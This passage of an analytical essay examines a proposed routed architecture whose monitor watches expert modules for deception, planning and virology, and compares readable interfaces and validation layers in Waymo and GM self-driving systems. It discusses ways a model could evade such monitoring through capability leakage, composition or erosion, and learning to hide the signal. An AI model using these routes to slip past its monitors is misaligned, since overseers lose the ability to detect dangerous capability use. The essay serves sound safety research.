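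Removal and monitoring depend on the same property. If a model can't do virology without its virology module, it has to use the module whenever it does virology, and the router will show this. But the separation has to be thorough. Suppose a model scores 90% on a multiple-choice virology test with the module and 60% without it, where guessing would give 25%. The share of its skill that lies elsewhere is

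(60 − 25)/(90 − 25) ≈ 54%

Such a model could answer many virology questions without alerting the monitor. This is also leakage, but of a capability rather than of information in a labelled score.

### The proposal of Watts and Sokol

Watts and Sokol, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a whole architecture based on this idea because GPT-6 Astra can reason without writing. Nobody has tested it yet. Text first passes through a "commander", a stack of layers that includes labelled experts for skills such as long-term planning, deception and avoiding detection. A router then sends each token to a general module or to specialist modules for subjects such as virology and hacking. A final stack of shared layers, the "interpreter", turns the results into output.

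A monitor would watch the routing in all three stages. Watts and Sokol expect the most useful warning to be a combination of signals, such as heavy use of the deception and planning experts together with the virology module. The system could respond by disabling the module, blocking certain tools or asking for human permission.

They also give rules for training. Developers would label texts and tasks by the capabilities involved, and either freeze the other modules or limit how much those modules learn. Developers should never penalise the model for setting off the monitor, because it might learn to hide the signal. They should also spread safety training across the whole model, because if refusals depend on one module, bypassing that module may remove them.

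Routing may be hard for a model to fake, because if knowledge exists only in one module, the model can't use that knowledge without producing the signal. But the signal contains little detail. Choosing one of eight modules takes three bits per token, which is enough to show that the model is using virology but not whether it is designing a vaccine or a weapon. Combinations of modules may also be less distinctive than Watts and Sokol hope. For example, a model would legitimately need its hacking, planning and evasion modules at once to answer a security engineer who asks how an intruder might avoid detection.

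Watts and Sokol list six weaknesses themselves:

| Weakness | What could go wrong | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | The capability sits in shared parameters, so the model can use it without the module | Freezing, masking and penalties during training should limit this |
| Composition | The model builds a dangerous skill from harmless ones, such as chemistry and planning | Using the proper module would be easier for the model |
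| Erosion | Reinforcement learning moves capabilities out of their modules | Developers can keep enforcing the separation throughout training |
| Shallow specialisation | Experts learn surface features instead of skills | Several methods together can force them to specialise |
| Cost | The model performs worse than an ordinary one | SGTM's cost was modest, and using only some modules saves computation |
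| Adoption | Companies would have to change their architecture or pretraining | Converting an existing model may work, but probably less well |

The reply on composition seems the weakest. It rests on a prediction about what will be easiest for a model, but the proposal is supposed to work even when a model has a reason to avoid the monitor. The commander adds to the problem because every token passes through this capable general model, and dangerous skills could develop there. Watts and Sokol accept this risk because they think the model would be worse without the commander.

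They propose five experiments, most of which a small laboratory could run. One would suppress a small model's chain of thought and check whether its routing reveals more about the capabilities it is using than its output does. The most informative would penalise a model for using an expert labelled for a particular skill, then test how the skill changes. If the skill gets worse, it depends on that expert. If it moves to another part of the network, similar pressure in normal training could also move skills to where the monitor would miss them.

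### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have a version of the same problem, and companies already use partly readable interfaces in them. In the older *modular* design, one component detects objects and predicts their movements, and another plans a route from the resulting list. Engineers can inspect the list, but the planner can't react to anything it leaves out. In an *end-to-end* design, a single network turns sensor data directly into steering or a planned path.

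Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a compromise that uses two encoders. One combines data from cameras, lidar and radar. The other, a vision-language model based on Google's Gemini, handles unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is still clear. Both feed a decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths, or *trajectories*, for the car.

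The components pass each other learned embeddings, vectors that people can't read directly. Waymo calls them a "rich interface" and trains the whole system end to end through them. The model also produces readable output, including objects, their properties and the layout of the road. Waymo uses this output to validate the car's behaviour, run simulations and provide feedback for training.

The embeddings bypass the readable output, so it is not a complete bottleneck. Suppose the object list gives a cyclist's position and speed, while the embeddings also encode that she is looking over her shoulder. If the car slows down, an engineer who reads only the list may not understand why. The decoder can also plan badly because of something misleading in the embeddings, even when the list is entirely correct. End-to-end training increases this risk because it shapes the embeddings to improve the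 driving, not to match the list.

The side path can also make the car safer. If the system fails to list a pedestrian behind a parked van, the embeddings may still contain enough evidence for the car to brake. A car that planned only from the list would not have that evidence. Koh and colleagues found the same trade-off with the birds, where forcing everything through named concepts made the predictions worse.

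Waymo adds a separate validation layer in the car, which checks the trajectories that the model generates. The check doesn't depend on why the model produced a path, so the layer can reject a trajectory through an occupied crossing whether the mistake came from the list, the embeddings or the decoder. A trajectory is also far easier to check than an embedding, because engineers can compare a path through space with explicit rules. For preventing collisions, it is better to monitor the trajectory than the interface between the encoder and the decoder.

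How much protection this adds depends on where the check gets its information. Suppose one in 10,000 of the model's plans is dangerous and the check misses one dangerous plan in 100. If the two kinds of error are independent, a dangerous plan gets through once in a million plans. Now suppose half of the dangerous plans arise because the encoder missed an object, and the check relies on the same encoder. The check will approve all of those, so a dangerous plan gets through about once in 20,000 plans, or 50 times as often. Waymo calls the layer separate and rigorous but doesn't say whether it has its own way of detecting objects. It does say that the readable output supports validation while the car is driving, which suggests the layer depends at least partly on the same encoders.

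General Motors describes a similar design in *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026). Perception decoders turn the shared embeddings into readable maps and tracks of moving objects. The trajectory generator receives both this readable output and the embeddings. Guardrails then check each trajectory against physics, the drivable space and safety margins.

This account is more explicit than Waymo's about the side path. Agarwal, who directs GM's onboard autonomy work, presents it as an advantage because it avoids the bottleneck between perception and behaviour that he thinks stops modular systems from adapting to new situations. He also expects the readable output to make it clearer which component caused a failure. The side path weakens that benefit. If a modular car drives badly despite a correct list of objects, the fault must lie after the list, but in GM's design it could also lie in the embeddings.

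The guardrails may also share errors with the planner. Agarwal writes that they can use the same perception output as the component that generates trajectories. Errors in that output could affect safety margins around other road users, which depend on detecting objects correctly, but not limits based on physics, such as how sharply a car can turn at a given speed.

Both accounts come from companies describing their own products. Waymo published its post in December 2025, when its cars had recently been in accidents that killed pets, according to *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025). A spokesperson denied that the post was a response to the bad press. Waymo reports more than 100 million driverless miles and less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers have. That record reflects everything, including the sensors, the training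 and the choice of roads, so we can't tell from it how much the readable output or the validation layer contributed. Agarwal gives no measurements. To separate these effects, a company would have to run the same car in simulation with the embeddings blocked and then with the validation layer switched off, and neither account reports such a test.
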